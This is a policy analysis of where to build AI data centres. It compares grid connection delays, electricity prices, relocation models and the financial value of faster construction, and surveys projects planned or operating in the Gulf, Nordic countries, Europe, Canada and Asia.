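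This problem is severe in South Korea. More than half of its power upgrade projects have run late in recent years, and the line from the east coast to the Seoul region is eight years behind its original date of 2019, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In India, a line between states typically takes 30 to 36 months, and land disputes often add years. India's electricity demand should also grow by 7% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). New data centres will have to compete with that growth, which is roughly 145 TWh, or about as much as fifteen of the hydro sites in the example would use.

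Weak grids delay projects and make them more expensive. *Powering data centers in emerging markets* (Cornell, 2026), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, estimates that backup power and duplicate connections can add 10 to 20% to the cost of a project where the public grid is unreliable. Cornell also notes that many of these countries have solar, wind or hydropower that they cannot fully use because they lack transmission. A data centre built nearby could use electricity that would otherwise be wasted, but it would need storage or gas when output is low.

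A country with an annual power surplus can still have little to spare at certain hours, which matters because data centres run around the clock. French wholesale prices were negative for about 6% of hours in 2025, but France also heats many homes with electricity, so its spare capacity shrinks on cold winter evenings. A flexible training site would have to slow down at those times.

France's government has identified twelve sites where land permitting is complete, and four others near power stations where it promises an almost immediate grid connection. In the UAE, officials can order state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. Australia gives regulatory priority to data centres that serve its national interests, for instance by funding renewable energy, which makes sense for a country that still gets 43% of its electricity from coal.

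The size of a country's power system also limits how much it can host. Iceland generates 19 TWh a year, and a one-gigawatt site would use nearly half of that. Norway, Sweden, Finland and Iceland together generate about 433 TWh a year, an average of 49 GW. American AI data centres could need about twice that by 2030, and Nordic homes and factories already use most of what the region generates. The Nordic countries could host several very large sites, but not a large part of the American build-out.

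A large power system does not guarantee a connection either. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the projected 2030 electricity demand of six large companies' data centres by a region's total generation capacity. Ireland scores almost 0.5, a sign of severe strain, while Japan and Australia score below 0.1. But Texas also scores below 0.1, and ICF sees no room for growth there beyond 2027. The index does not measure how much of a region's capacity is free.

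### A global model of where to build

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, try to account for many of these limits at once. They ask where to put the data centres that local grids cannot connect in time, given that data is easier to move than electricity. Their model starts from 12,445 existing data-centre clusters and uses IEA scenarios for growth to 2030. It then calculates how much new capacity to build in each place and whether that capacity should use the grid or generate its own power. It covers 149 countries, with detailed power networks for the major data-centre markets.

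The model looks for the plan with the lowest value of

*Z* = *C* + *λK*

where *C* is the total yearly cost, *K* is the data-centre capacity that still has no connection in 2030, and *λ* is a penalty for each unit of that capacity. The yearly cost includes electricity, operation and the construction cost, which the model spreads over the data centre's lifetime at a rate that reflects the risk of investing in each country. Every plan must respect the limits of local power lines, water, land and fibre access. Work that is sensitive to delay has to stay within 100 milliseconds of its users. With the model's other assumptions, that allows a distance of about 7,900 km, more than enough to cross the North Atlantic. The model assumes that 5% of computing cannot move at all.

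Qu and colleagues run 36 scenarios, which combine four paths for data-centre growth with nine for climate policy. The growth paths range from slow ("Headwinds") to fast ("Lift-Off"). The climate paths range from no new policy to immediate cuts that would limit warming to 1.5 °C.

If every region relies on building more power lines and on-site generation, 10 to 15% of the world's data-centre capacity still has no connection in 2030. Moving the computing elsewhere would bring more than 95% of that delayed capacity online. Nearly 90% of the capacity that moves comes from the United States and Europe. The destinations depend on how fast the industry grows:

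- **Slow growth.** The United States is the source of 44.8% of the relocated capacity, followed by Britain with 14.3% and France with 9.4%. Canada receives 46.7%, thanks to its hydropower, cold climate and cheap land. Norway receives 17.8%, Sweden 4.9% and Finland 3.8%.
- **Fast growth.** The American share of the relocated capacity rises to 47.1%, but Canada's share as a host falls to 29.3% because good sites run short. The Nordic countries fill up too, and the Middle East takes more than 40% of what leaves Europe.

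Under slow growth, relocation cuts the average construction cost from $17.70 per watt of IT power, the figure for building on-site generation near existing hubs, to $9.60. Across the growth scenarios, it reduces construction costs by 44 to 47% and energy costs by 17 to 20%. It also avoids 34 to 67 GW of new transmission capacity.

In the model, yearly emissions from the new data centres fall by 38%, from 184.9 to 114.8 million tonnes of CO2, even after adding 13.1 million tonnes for sending data around the world. Moving capacity from the United States to Canada saves 54.4 million tonnes, and moving it from central and western Europe to the Nordic countries saves 20.9 million. But emissions in the Middle East and North Africa rise by 29.4 million tonnes. The move from Europe to North Africa alone adds 16.8 million tonnes to the world total, because North African power is dirtier. The model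 allows this move because it minimises cost and delay rather than emissions.

### How far to trust the model

The headline saving of 46% on construction ($9.6 billion against $17.7 billion) excludes servers, networking and AI chips. Epoch AI puts these at $26 billion per gigawatt. Adding that to both figures raises them to $35.6 billion and $43.7 billion, which reduces the saving to about 19%.

Even 19% is probably too high for an American developer, because the baseline is expensive. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay for its gas generators, on-site power adds a little over $3 billion per gigawatt of IT power, less than half of the $8.1 billion that relocation supposedly saves. The model's on-site option can also include wind, solar, storage and costly land. A company willing to burn gas in Texas would save much less by moving.

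The result for Canada needs the most caution. If every relocated kilowatt-hour replaced American gas power emitting 500 grams with Canadian power emitting nothing, saving 54.4 million tonnes would take about 109 TWh a year, and more if the Canadian power had any emissions. That is about a sixth of Canada's total generation and 16 times its 2025 surplus. Canada would have to build the equivalent of more than 12 GW of clean power running around the clock by 2030, or take electricity away from existing customers and exports. Canada may still be a good place to build, but the model's emissions saving depends on power plants that mostly don't exist yet.

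The model may underrate France, which has the largest surplus in the table but is only the third-largest source of relocated capacity under slow growth. This may be because the model accounts for high European land prices and local grid limits. But the French government is offering sites near power stations to get around those grid limits, so a developer should probably give more weight to a firm connection offer at one of these sites than to the model's national estimate.

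The study also covers all data centres, while allied hosting mainly concerns frontier training. AI servers account for only 15% of the electricity demand in the model, which treats a quarter of their work as free to run anywhere at any time. Training is much more mobile, so the limits on delay are stricter than necessary. This has little effect, because a 10% change in the share of flexible work changes the delayed capacity by less than 1.8%. A more serious gap is that the listed constraints set no minimum size for a site. Small amounts of spare capacity spread across many grids would help ordinary cloud services, but a large training cluster needs hundreds of megawatts in one place.

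Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out data security and energy security. It therefore rates the Arabian Peninsula as attractive without allowing for war, and treats China as an acceptable host. Recent investment has left Chinese utilities with room for new loads, so almost all of China's share of the relocated capacity would connect through the public grid. An alliance that wants to keep its computing out of China would have to put that capacity somewhere that ranks lower in the model, at a higher cost or with a longer wait.

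## How much is cheap power worth compared with fast construction?

For the owner of an AI data centre, opening about three months sooner is worth as much as paying Norwegian instead of American electricity prices for twelve years. This assumes compute keeps selling at roughly 2026 prices. If compute prices fell by half, cheap power would matter more than speed.

### What an AI data centre costs

Most of the capital cost is chips and other IT equipment, which cost about the same everywhere. Bank of America, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, puts this share at about 80%. Epoch AI's figures of $26 billion out of $38 billion per gigawatt give 68%, as does its earlier estimate of $30 billion out of $44 billion. Cheap land and labour can therefore reduce only the remaining 20 to 32%. If that part cost a quarter less in the host country, the total would fall by 5 to 8%.

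Electricity is a smaller share still. To compare it with equipment, Epoch AI converts each purchase into a yearly cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor:

*CRF* = *r*(1 + *r*)^*N* / ((1 + *r*)^*N* − 1)

Here *r* is the yearly cost of capital and *N* is the number of years the equipment lasts. The factor is 0.13 for the building and 0.24 for servers and networking, so $26 billion of that equipment costs about $6.2 billion a year. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power.

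Epoch AI assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kWh, a PUE of 1.14 and an average load of 71%. On those assumptions, the site uses about 7.1 TWh a year, which costs $590 million, or 7% of the yearly total. Lowering the electricity price by a quarter, roughly Norway's advantage over the United States, would cut that total by less than 2%. The life of the chips matters far more, since the yearly total is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

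Power looks much more important to a company that owns the building but not the chips. The consulting firm McKinsey compared 100 MW sites in five countries and found that the lifetime cost, excluding IT hardware, ranged from roughly $200 per megawatt-hour of energy used in eastern China to almost $380 in London. Electricity prices explained nearly 60% of that gap. This may be why host countries advertise cheap electricity so heavily, although it makes little difference to the company that pays for the chips. McKinsey concludes that even for landlords, better schedules are often worth more than lower costs.

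### What a delay costs

In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues published a financial model of the same 100 MW site in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, Britain and the United States. The model adds up the site's revenue, costs and taxes over twelve years, plus a resale value of eight times average yearly operating profit. It discounts future money at 6% a year after inflation, an estimate of the big technology companies' cost of capital.

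The site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips and replaces them every four years. Customers pay $10 per chip-hour at first, and the chips are busy 70% of the time. Revenue reaches nearly $200 million a month at full capacity but could drop to tens of millions before the chips are replaced. The model averages two cases, one where the site runs on gas generators until it has a grid connection and one where it waits for the grid.

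An American site is worth about $10 billion on these assumptions. Various changes would reduce that value:

| Change at an American site | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | 877 |
| Opens one year late | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Typical state tax breaks end | 338 |
| Electricity price rises by half | 221 |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on to buyers | 172 |
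| On-site turbines cost twice as much | 168 |
| Hot climate instead of Finland's | 60 |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the cost of a one-year delay at about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's value. Nearly all of it seems to come from discounting, with a late site in the model earning much the same money later. At a 6% discount rate, moving every payment and receipt back by a year reduces the value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%.

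Real delays can cost more than that if chips sit idle. The IT equipment for 100 MW costs about $2.6 billion, so using Epoch AI's factor of 0.24, each year it sits in a warehouse costs about $620 million. Developers usually avoid this by taking delivery at the end of construction. But if they sign longer contracts with chip makers, delivery dates may become fixed, and a construction delay could then cost about twice the model's estimate.

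A developer of frontier models also loses ground to its rivals when a site opens late. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a site that was meant to match the record but opened a year late would have less than a third of the record capacity. The financial model leaves out this loss, which may be the largest for frontier training.

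### How long each country takes

The estimated time to power is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take between two and three years.

The American figure is an average of 18 months for sites that start on their own gas generators and 30 months for sites that wait for the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines would look more like Germany's if developers could not generate their own power. Some states also issue permits quickly. Texas approved a 360 MW power plant for OpenAI's Abilene site six days after the application, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

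The UAE comes first in the ranking, with a site worth 3.5% more than an American one. The United States is second, followed by Finland and Canada, then India in fifth place. Germany is last. A change of about a year reorders the list:

- If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.
- If they were nine months faster, it would overtake the UAE.
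- If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.
- If the UAE took 18 months longer, for instance because of war, it would fall to fourth.

A one-year delay costs the United States 5.5% and puts it behind Finland, Canada and India, so these leading countries must all be within 5.5% of it.

Speed accounts for less of the UAE's 3.5% lead than Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest. At a 6% discount rate, opening two months earlier is worth only about 1%, so most of the lead must come from something else, such as lower taxes or cheaper construction. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, compares 100 MW sites in the UAE and the United States without counting differences in grid connection times. It finds similar total costs, with cheaper energy in the United States and cheaper buildings in the UAE. GovAI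 suggests that American companies may be interested in the UAE because of subsidies, or as insurance against delays at home.

### A discount of $30 per megawatt-hour

Suppose electricity costs $30 per MWh (3 cents per kWh) less in a host country than at an American site. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2, running at full load, uses 100 × 1.2 × 8,760 = 1,051,200 MWh a year, so the discount would save it about $31.5 million a year.

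Over twelve years at a 6% discount rate, these savings are worth about $264 million today, before tax. A delay of five to six months would cancel them out. Scaling down the model's $441 million for a doubled price of about $75 per MWh gives $176 million, or just under four months of delay. This estimate is probably lower because the model's chips are idle 30% of the time and part of any saving goes to tax.

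A discount of $30 per MWh is also generous. According to the IEA, industrial electricity in Norway cost only $16 per MWh less than in the United States in 2024. For the same site, that difference would save $16.8 million a year, or about $141 million over twelve years. A Norwegian site that opened more than three months after its American alternative would lose more from the delay than it saved on power.

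### How much depends on the assumptions

The price of compute affects the site's value more than anything else in the model. A 5% rise in revenue raises that value by about 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States.

The model's starting revenue is equivalent to about $24 billion a year per gigawatt, and market estimates fall well above and below that. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) estimate that renting a gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year at a conservative $3 per chip-hour, but they report that large amounts of compute available within a few months sell for up to $50 billion. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the article, had earlier estimated $10 to 12 billion and said that opening a 400 MW site six months sooner was "worth billions". That figure is about right for six months of the site's revenue, but a delay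 loses the owner that much only if the revenue is never recovered.

If revenue were halved to $12 billion a year, the model's conclusion would reverse, and cheap power would be worth more than fast construction. The site's value would fall by about 85%, to $1.5 billion, if each 5% cut in revenue still reduced it by 8.5% over such a large change. A one-year delay would then cost only about $85 million, because there would be so little profit to postpone. Doubling the electricity price would still cost roughly $441 million, and even Norway's modest discount would be worth more than finishing a year earlier. A one-year delay would cost the same as doubled electricity prices if revenue fell by only about 11%.

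Scarcity has the opposite effect. If buyers pay $50 billion a year for compute now and much less later, a late site misses its highest-earning year, and delay costs far more than $550 million. In late 2026 this case looked more realistic, at least for frontier developers. But a site gains from opening early only once, while a host country's cheap power saves money for decades. A company that expects compute to become plentiful should therefore give the electricity price more weight than the model does.

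The model also uses the same revenue per chip for every country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud prices for an older generation of chips and found that most countries were within a 10% band, but prices in South Korea were 23% higher. A 10% difference in revenue would change a site's value by about 17%, which is more than enough to reorder the top of the ranking. The assumption of equal revenue is a bigger problem for inference, where customers may pay extra for a nearby site, than for training, where a developer has little reason to pay more for a chip in Seoul than for one in Texas.

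Phillips-Robins and colleagues call all their timelines subjective and have moderate-to-low confidence in those outside the United States. For the United States, they used 20 sites from Epoch AI's database. These sites took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 with grid power. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because grid queues have lengthened and the database may favour fast projects. Their estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India relies mainly on two projects by one company, and their UAE estimate relies largely on one unfinished site. An error of six months changes a site's value by about 3%, so the ranking of Finland, Canada and India is unreliable.

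Discounting by whole years distorts the shorter delays. One extra month can move the purchase of the chips into the next year of the model, which makes the site look *more* valuable. Applying the same 6% rate continuously to a $10 billion site gives smoother figures:

| Delay | Loss in the model ($ million) | Loss with continuous discounting ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 178 | 145 |
| 6 months | 353 | 287 |
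| 12 months | 543 | 566 |
| 18 months | 877 | 837 |

The model overstates delays of three and six months by almost a quarter, but the one-year figure is sound.

Finally, 100 MW is only a tenth the size of the largest sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because most costs grow in proportion to computing power. That is reasonable for costs but less so for time, because a grid that can connect 100 MW in three years may need new power stations and transmission lines before it can connect a gigawatt. Most of the American sites behind the estimates are already much larger than 100 MW, while the two main Indian ones are 80 and 134 MW, so the American lead over India for a frontier site is probably bigger than in the model.

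### Why another model chooses Canada

Qu and colleagues' model moves much of the delayed American capacity to Canada. It minimises the cost of buildings and energy but leaves out the cost of chips. It covers only 2030, so a site gains nothing by opening in 2027 instead of 2029, which removes most of the financial advantage of building in Texas.

The two models also use different land costs for American sites. In Qu and colleagues' model, land adds $2.11 per watt to the cost of an American data centre that generates its own power, or $211 million for 100 MW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the land for a site of that size at about $61 million. Much of the difference may be land for wind and solar farms, which a gas-powered site doesn't need.

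A developer in a hurry can afford on-site gas, even though it is expensive. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a complete power plant for an off-grid data centre costs about $5 billion per gigawatt, well above the roughly $3 billion that Anthropic's purchase implies for generators alone. At that price, a 100 MW plant would cost about $500 million, slightly less than a one-year delay. So a developer could pay for the entire plant, use it for only one year while waiting for the grid, and still roughly break even.

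The option is getting harder to use, though. Holbrook and colleagues report that permit delays forced two prominent American projects to switch to less polluting fuel cells, that pipeline delays also affected one of them, and that labour shortages are worsening across the industry.

The two models' results conflict less than their maps suggest, because the models estimate different things. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the value of a typical project in a favourable part of each country, while Qu and colleagues look for sites for projects that the local grid cannot connect in time. If the American site in the first model is delayed by a year, Finland and Canada rank ahead of the United States, which is close to the second model's result. A developer with a good site in Texas should therefore build there, while one facing a long wait for a grid connection in Virginia should look at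 Canada.

### Subsidies or faster connections

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should shorten the wait for power and stop subsidising a profitable industry. They write that money spent on cheaper electricity for data centres is "likely to be money wasted". The EU's plan for AI "gigafactories" supports their view that public money does not speed up construction. The EU promised up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each, but more than a year after the announcement, construction had not begun on any.

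India offers a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign data-centre operators that serve customers abroad, which could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars. That is about as much as a developer would gain from opening a year earlier, and in an optimistic case it would lift India above the United States in the ranking. The objection is the cost to the Indian public. Some of the revenue that India gives up may go to the US Treasury, because American companies would still owe American tax on their worldwide profits.

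The Indian government could reasonably reply that it can pass a tax break in one budget, whereas a new power line between states takes about three years even without a land dispute. American states also offer tax breaks. Without them, an American site would be worth $338 million less, so subsidies partly explain why the United States ranks second.

Britain has a good case for discounting electricity in its AI Growth Zones, which also offer faster planning decisions and grid connections. British industry pays about three times the American price for electricity. By the model's figures, the higher price costs a 100 MW site roughly $880 million compared with an American one, while Britain's extra ten months of construction cost about $470 million. Expensive power is therefore a bigger handicap than slow construction, although a subsidy would only shift the cost to taxpayers or other electricity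 users.

Gulf governments can also help by finding customers. Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, writing for a Saudi energy research centre, think Saudi Arabia could become a regional hub for AI computing. They find most of the cost savings come when a data centre moves from partial to steady use. This fits the American model, in which a little more revenue is worth more than any likely saving on power. But a government that guarantees demand risks having to keep paying if the price of compute falls.

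The evidence supports speeding up grid connections more clearly than speeding up planning permission. The timelines start after a project has its main permits, so they leave out most of the time that planning reform would save. One data-centre operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers usually seek permits at several sites at once while planning continues, and that getting power takes longer.

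Charging for a place in the queue is a cheap way to shorten it. People in the industry say developers withdraw two-thirds of their requests for data-centre power when they have to pay. Governments can also add supply sooner by letting new power stations connect before all grid upgrades are finished and asking them to reduce output when lines are full. Texas connects power stations in two to three years this way, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States. Britain introduced a similar rule in 2010 and cut the average wait by five years, but it pays generators for the output they lose, which costs consumers at least £1 billion a year.

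A government that can shorten the wait is in a strong position to bargain. It can offer priority to developers who pay for grid upgrades, bring new clean power or agree to use less electricity when supply is tight. Since waiting one year less is worth about $550 million to the owner of a 100 MW site, the owner could accept expensive conditions and still gain overall.

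## What has been built or contracted in allied countries?

Companies and governments have announced tens of gigawatts of AI data centres in allied and partner countries, but far less is running. The named projects with published operating figures had a total of roughly 150 MW running in November 2026, about a seventh of the capacity at New Carlisle. The largest project, in Abu Dhabi, finished its first two buildings in December but has not opened yet. None of these sites is known to train frontier models.

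The table lists the main projects. Plans from 2025 show what the backers intended then, and construction may have advanced since. A dash means no reliable information was available.

| Site | Power source | Owner and operator | Intended user | Planned (MW) | Running (MW) | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | Nuclear, solar, gas | G42; OpenAI and Oracle to operate the first gigawatt | Emirati government and businesses, among others | 5,000 | 0 | First 200 MW in testing |
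| Ajman, UAE | – | Khazna (G42) | – | 100 | – | Near handover |
| Humain–xAI, Saudi Arabia | – | Humain | xAI | 500 | – | Announced in 2025 |
| Narvik, Norway | Hydropower | Nscale; Nordscale Operations | Microsoft, and OpenAI through Microsoft | 230 | 0 | Under construction |
| Glomfjord, Norway | Hydropower | Nscale | – | 30 | 6.4 | Partly operating |
| Strängnäs, Sweden | Swedish grid | Brookfield | – | 750 | – | Announced in 2025 |
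| Mäntsälä, Finland | Finnish grid | Nebius | Many customers | 75 | – | Expanding in 2025 |
| Sines, Portugal | – | Start Campus; Nscale supplies chips | Microsoft | About 20 at first | – | Larger delivery due from late 2027 |
| Fouju, France | French grid | French, Emirati and American investors | Mistral, among others | 1,400 | – | Opening planned for 2028 |
| Project Southgate, Australia | – | Firmus | – | 1,600 | 43 | Partly operating |
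| Visakhapatnam, India | – | Google | Google | About 1,000 | – | Announced in 2025 |
| Sakai, Japan | – | SoftBank | SoftBank | 150 | – | Opening planned for 2026 |
| Ulsan, South Korea | – | SK Group and Amazon | – | 100 | – | Opening planned for 2027 |

### The Gulf

The UAE–US AI Campus would be the largest project of its kind outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, should cost about $30 billion. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres.

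In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala, promised that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that more than 5,000 people were working on the site at the time. The two buildings were announced as finished on 8 December 2026, about ten weeks after that quarter ended. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling before customers' work begins, so none of the capacity is running yet.

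Even so, the project has moved quickly, with the buildings finished just under 19 months after the launch. If the chips start running in early 2027, the total time will be close to the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a typical Emirati site.

The other 4 GW are much less certain. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising them because of Iran's attacks, and four of the six said the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned. Spreading out the buildings would matter little for serving users but more for training, which is easiest with all the chips in one place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an Emirati site would be worth 3.5% more than an American one without the war, but 1.7% less with a six-month delay and higher construction and insurance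 costs.

Stargate UAE seems intended more for inference than for training. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi* lists fast responses to users, scientific discovery and services for industries such as energy. Oracle chairman Larry Ellison has said the finished site could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. Neither description rules out training, and OpenAI will help operate the site. But the first 200 MW only about matches the capacity Abilene was already running in December 2025, so the site will open roughly a year behind one of the leading American sites.

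Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, is also preparing to hand over a 100 MW site in Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). The site's intended user is unknown.

In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned AI company Humain and xAI announced a 500 MW data centre in November 2025. It is one of the few foreign projects with a frontier developer as its named main customer, which makes training there plausible. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, counts three Saudi announcements of a gigawatt or more each, totalling 3.5 GW.

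### Narvik and the other Nordic sites

OpenAI originally planned to be the first customer at the Narvik site and take about half of its capacity. It now plans to rent capacity there through Microsoft, which costs less, as Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports. A frontier developer may therefore still use the site, but whether it will train models there is unknown.

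In May 2026 Nscale (2026) announced $790 million of committed loans from five lenders. It also has an option to borrow the same amount again for a further 115 MW, but the lenders have not committed to this. Since 115 MW is half of the planned 230 MW, the committed loans probably cover only the other half. The building contracts cover only 100 MW. OpenAI's launch announcement had mentioned a later expansion of 290 MW on top of the original 230 MW.

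Nscale's smaller site at Glomfjord, also in northern Norway, is already operating but is about six months late. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on Datacenter Dynamics, gives 6.4 MW running out of a planned 30 MW in October. A transformer fire destroyed electrical equipment in December 2025, and the cooling system later leaked, but neither seems to have caused much of the delay. Slow construction and restrictions from local authorities probably mattered more. Nscale has moored a floating hotel nearby so builders can live closer to the site. Places with spare hydropower are often remote, so developers there may have to bring in workers.

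Nscale also planned to install about 4,600 chips at Keflavik in Iceland from 2026, drawing 15 MW of geothermal and hydroelectric power, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. In Sweden, the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a 750 MW AI data centre at Strängnäs in June 2025. In Finland, the neocloud Nebius has been expanding its Mäntsälä site to 75 MW. Nebius rents chips to many customers, so some customers probably train models there, but 75 MW is far too small for the largest training runs.

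### Where Anthropic's Nscale capacity will stand

The computing capacity that Anthropic has contracted from Nscale, a British company, will be in West Virginia rather than in an allied country. In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay about $45 billion over six years for some 460 MW at Nscale's Monarch campus, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026). The campus will have its own gas-fired power plant, and the chips should start running in late 2027. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the site in March but withdrew over the summer.

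The deal covers the first of three buildings. On 29 September Anthropic used its right to negotiate for the second, which gave the companies 60 days to reach an agreement, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). A deal for that building would give Anthropic a similar right to negotiate for the third. All three are on the same American campus, so none would add compute in an allied country. Anthropic has disclosed commitments to renewable power in Norway and Canada, which suggests it will use some capacity there under other contracts.

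The West Virginia capacity is also far from certain. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nscale had no committed financing for the capacity in September, according to the company's prospectus for a New York share listing. The November version of the prospectus still listed no financing agreement, and Anthropic may be able to cancel if Nscale delivers late. Nscale believes it can raise the money in time.

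According to its prospectus, Nscale had about 50,000 chips running in November, out of 461,000 that its contracts require. The company put its active and contracted capacity at 1.37 GW. Two US sites, Monarch's first building and a 234 MW site in Barstow, Texas, would account for about half of that. So Nscale, a European company that advertises its Nordic hydropower, is placing much of its capacity in the United States.

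### Britain, France and the EU gigafactories

In September 2025, OpenAI chose Cobalt Park, part of an AI Growth Zone in north-east England, for Stargate UK. It planned to start with up to 8,000 chips and perhaps grow to 31,000, but paused the project in spring 2026, shortly before giving up its direct deal in Norway (Knobloch, *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway*). *Microsoft Takes Over Norway Stargate Site as OpenAI Reworks Europe Strategy*, Particle.news' summary of press reports, attributes the pause to high industrial power prices and uncertain rules on training data.

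A growth zone can shorten the wait for planning permission, but neither complaint is about planning. It leaves copyright law unchanged, and British electricity is still expensive. Other customers may still want the buildings. Google, for example, is taking Nscale's London data centre, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*.

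France's largest project is a 1.4 GW campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Its backers are the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the Emirati fund MGX, Nvidia and Mistral, France's leading AI developer. In 2025 they planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and open in 2028. Mistral develops its own models, so the site may well train them. That would strengthen a European developer but would not solve American companies' power problems. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the gigawatt projects in France and Australia to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

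The EU's gigafactory plan had drawn 76 non-binding proposals by June 2025. The European Commission then delayed its formal call for bids, and construction had not started a year later. Part of the difficulty may be that the programme asks governments and companies to form consortia before anyone has a site with power. The Abilene project, by contrast, started with a site, a customer and a way to generate electricity.

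Portugal could overtake both programmes without a flagship scheme. Nscale's first installation at Sines needs only about 20 MW, but the company has promised Microsoft more than 66,000 newer Nvidia chips there from late 2027, according to The Next Web (2026). Those chips would probably need well over 100 MW. Since the site is meant for Microsoft's European customers, most of its capacity will probably serve users rather than train models.

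### Canada, Australia and Asia

Canada ranks first as a destination in Qu and colleagues' model, and Europe 2031 counts two Canadian announcements, of 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW. But two provinces have limited how much grid power new projects can get. In June 2025 Alberta's grid operator capped new connections for large users at 1,200 MW until 2028, when it already had requests for more than 16,000 MW. A single 1,000 MW campus could use most of that allowance. Alberta encourages developers to bring their own power plants, but in practice these mostly burn gas, which removes much of the environmental reason for going to Canada. British Columbia, which has much cleaner power, decided later in 2025 to offer AI projects only 300 MW every two years, through a competition.

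Australia's Project Southgate had 43 MW running in October 2026, less than 3% of its planned 1.6 GW. Its developer, the neocloud Firmus, had just ended its partnership with the data-centre company CDC and abandoned a share listing because of unstable markets. Firmus still intends to build and is looking for private money. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues had listed Australia, Italy and South Korea among the allies with no major known AI cluster in operation, so the 43 MW was either too new or too small to count.

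South Korea has announced projects of 3 GW and 1 GW. A smaller, 100 MW data centre at Ulsan may open sooner, as SK Group and Amazon planned to open it in stages from 2027. In Japan, SoftBank planned to open a 150 MW data centre in 2026 in a former display factory at Sakai. A disused factory is a sensible choice because it already has a large building and a strong power connection. SoftBank intended to use the site mainly for AI services, some based on OpenAI's models.

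India's plans are among the largest, with announced projects of 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW. One of the gigawatt-scale projects is Google's at Visakhapatnam. Google owns its chips and trains its own frontier models, so it could train them there, but it has presented the project mainly as a hub for cloud and AI services in India. Experience with construction in India is mixed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the American company Colt took six years to open a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai, while the first phase at Abilene took 13 months. The comparison is a little unfair because Colt's six years start with the purchase of the land, although a developer does have to wait through all of that time.

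### Grid limits and opposition in host countries

Ireland has attracted so many data centres that it has had to turn new ones away. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator has in effect refused new connections around Dublin until 2028. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new projects elsewhere if they provide generation or storage that matches their demand. This is close to the American approach of building a power plant beside the data centre, so Ireland is a poor choice for developers trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection in the United States.

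The Netherlands has limited data centres through planning law. In 2022 the government stopped issuing permits for the largest ones for nine months, and it has since allowed them only in parts of two northern municipalities. Meta also dropped a large project at Zeewolde in 2022, after farmers, residents and national politicians objected to giving farmland and renewable power to a company that would create few local jobs. The same objection could arise in any host country, and more easily when the users are abroad.

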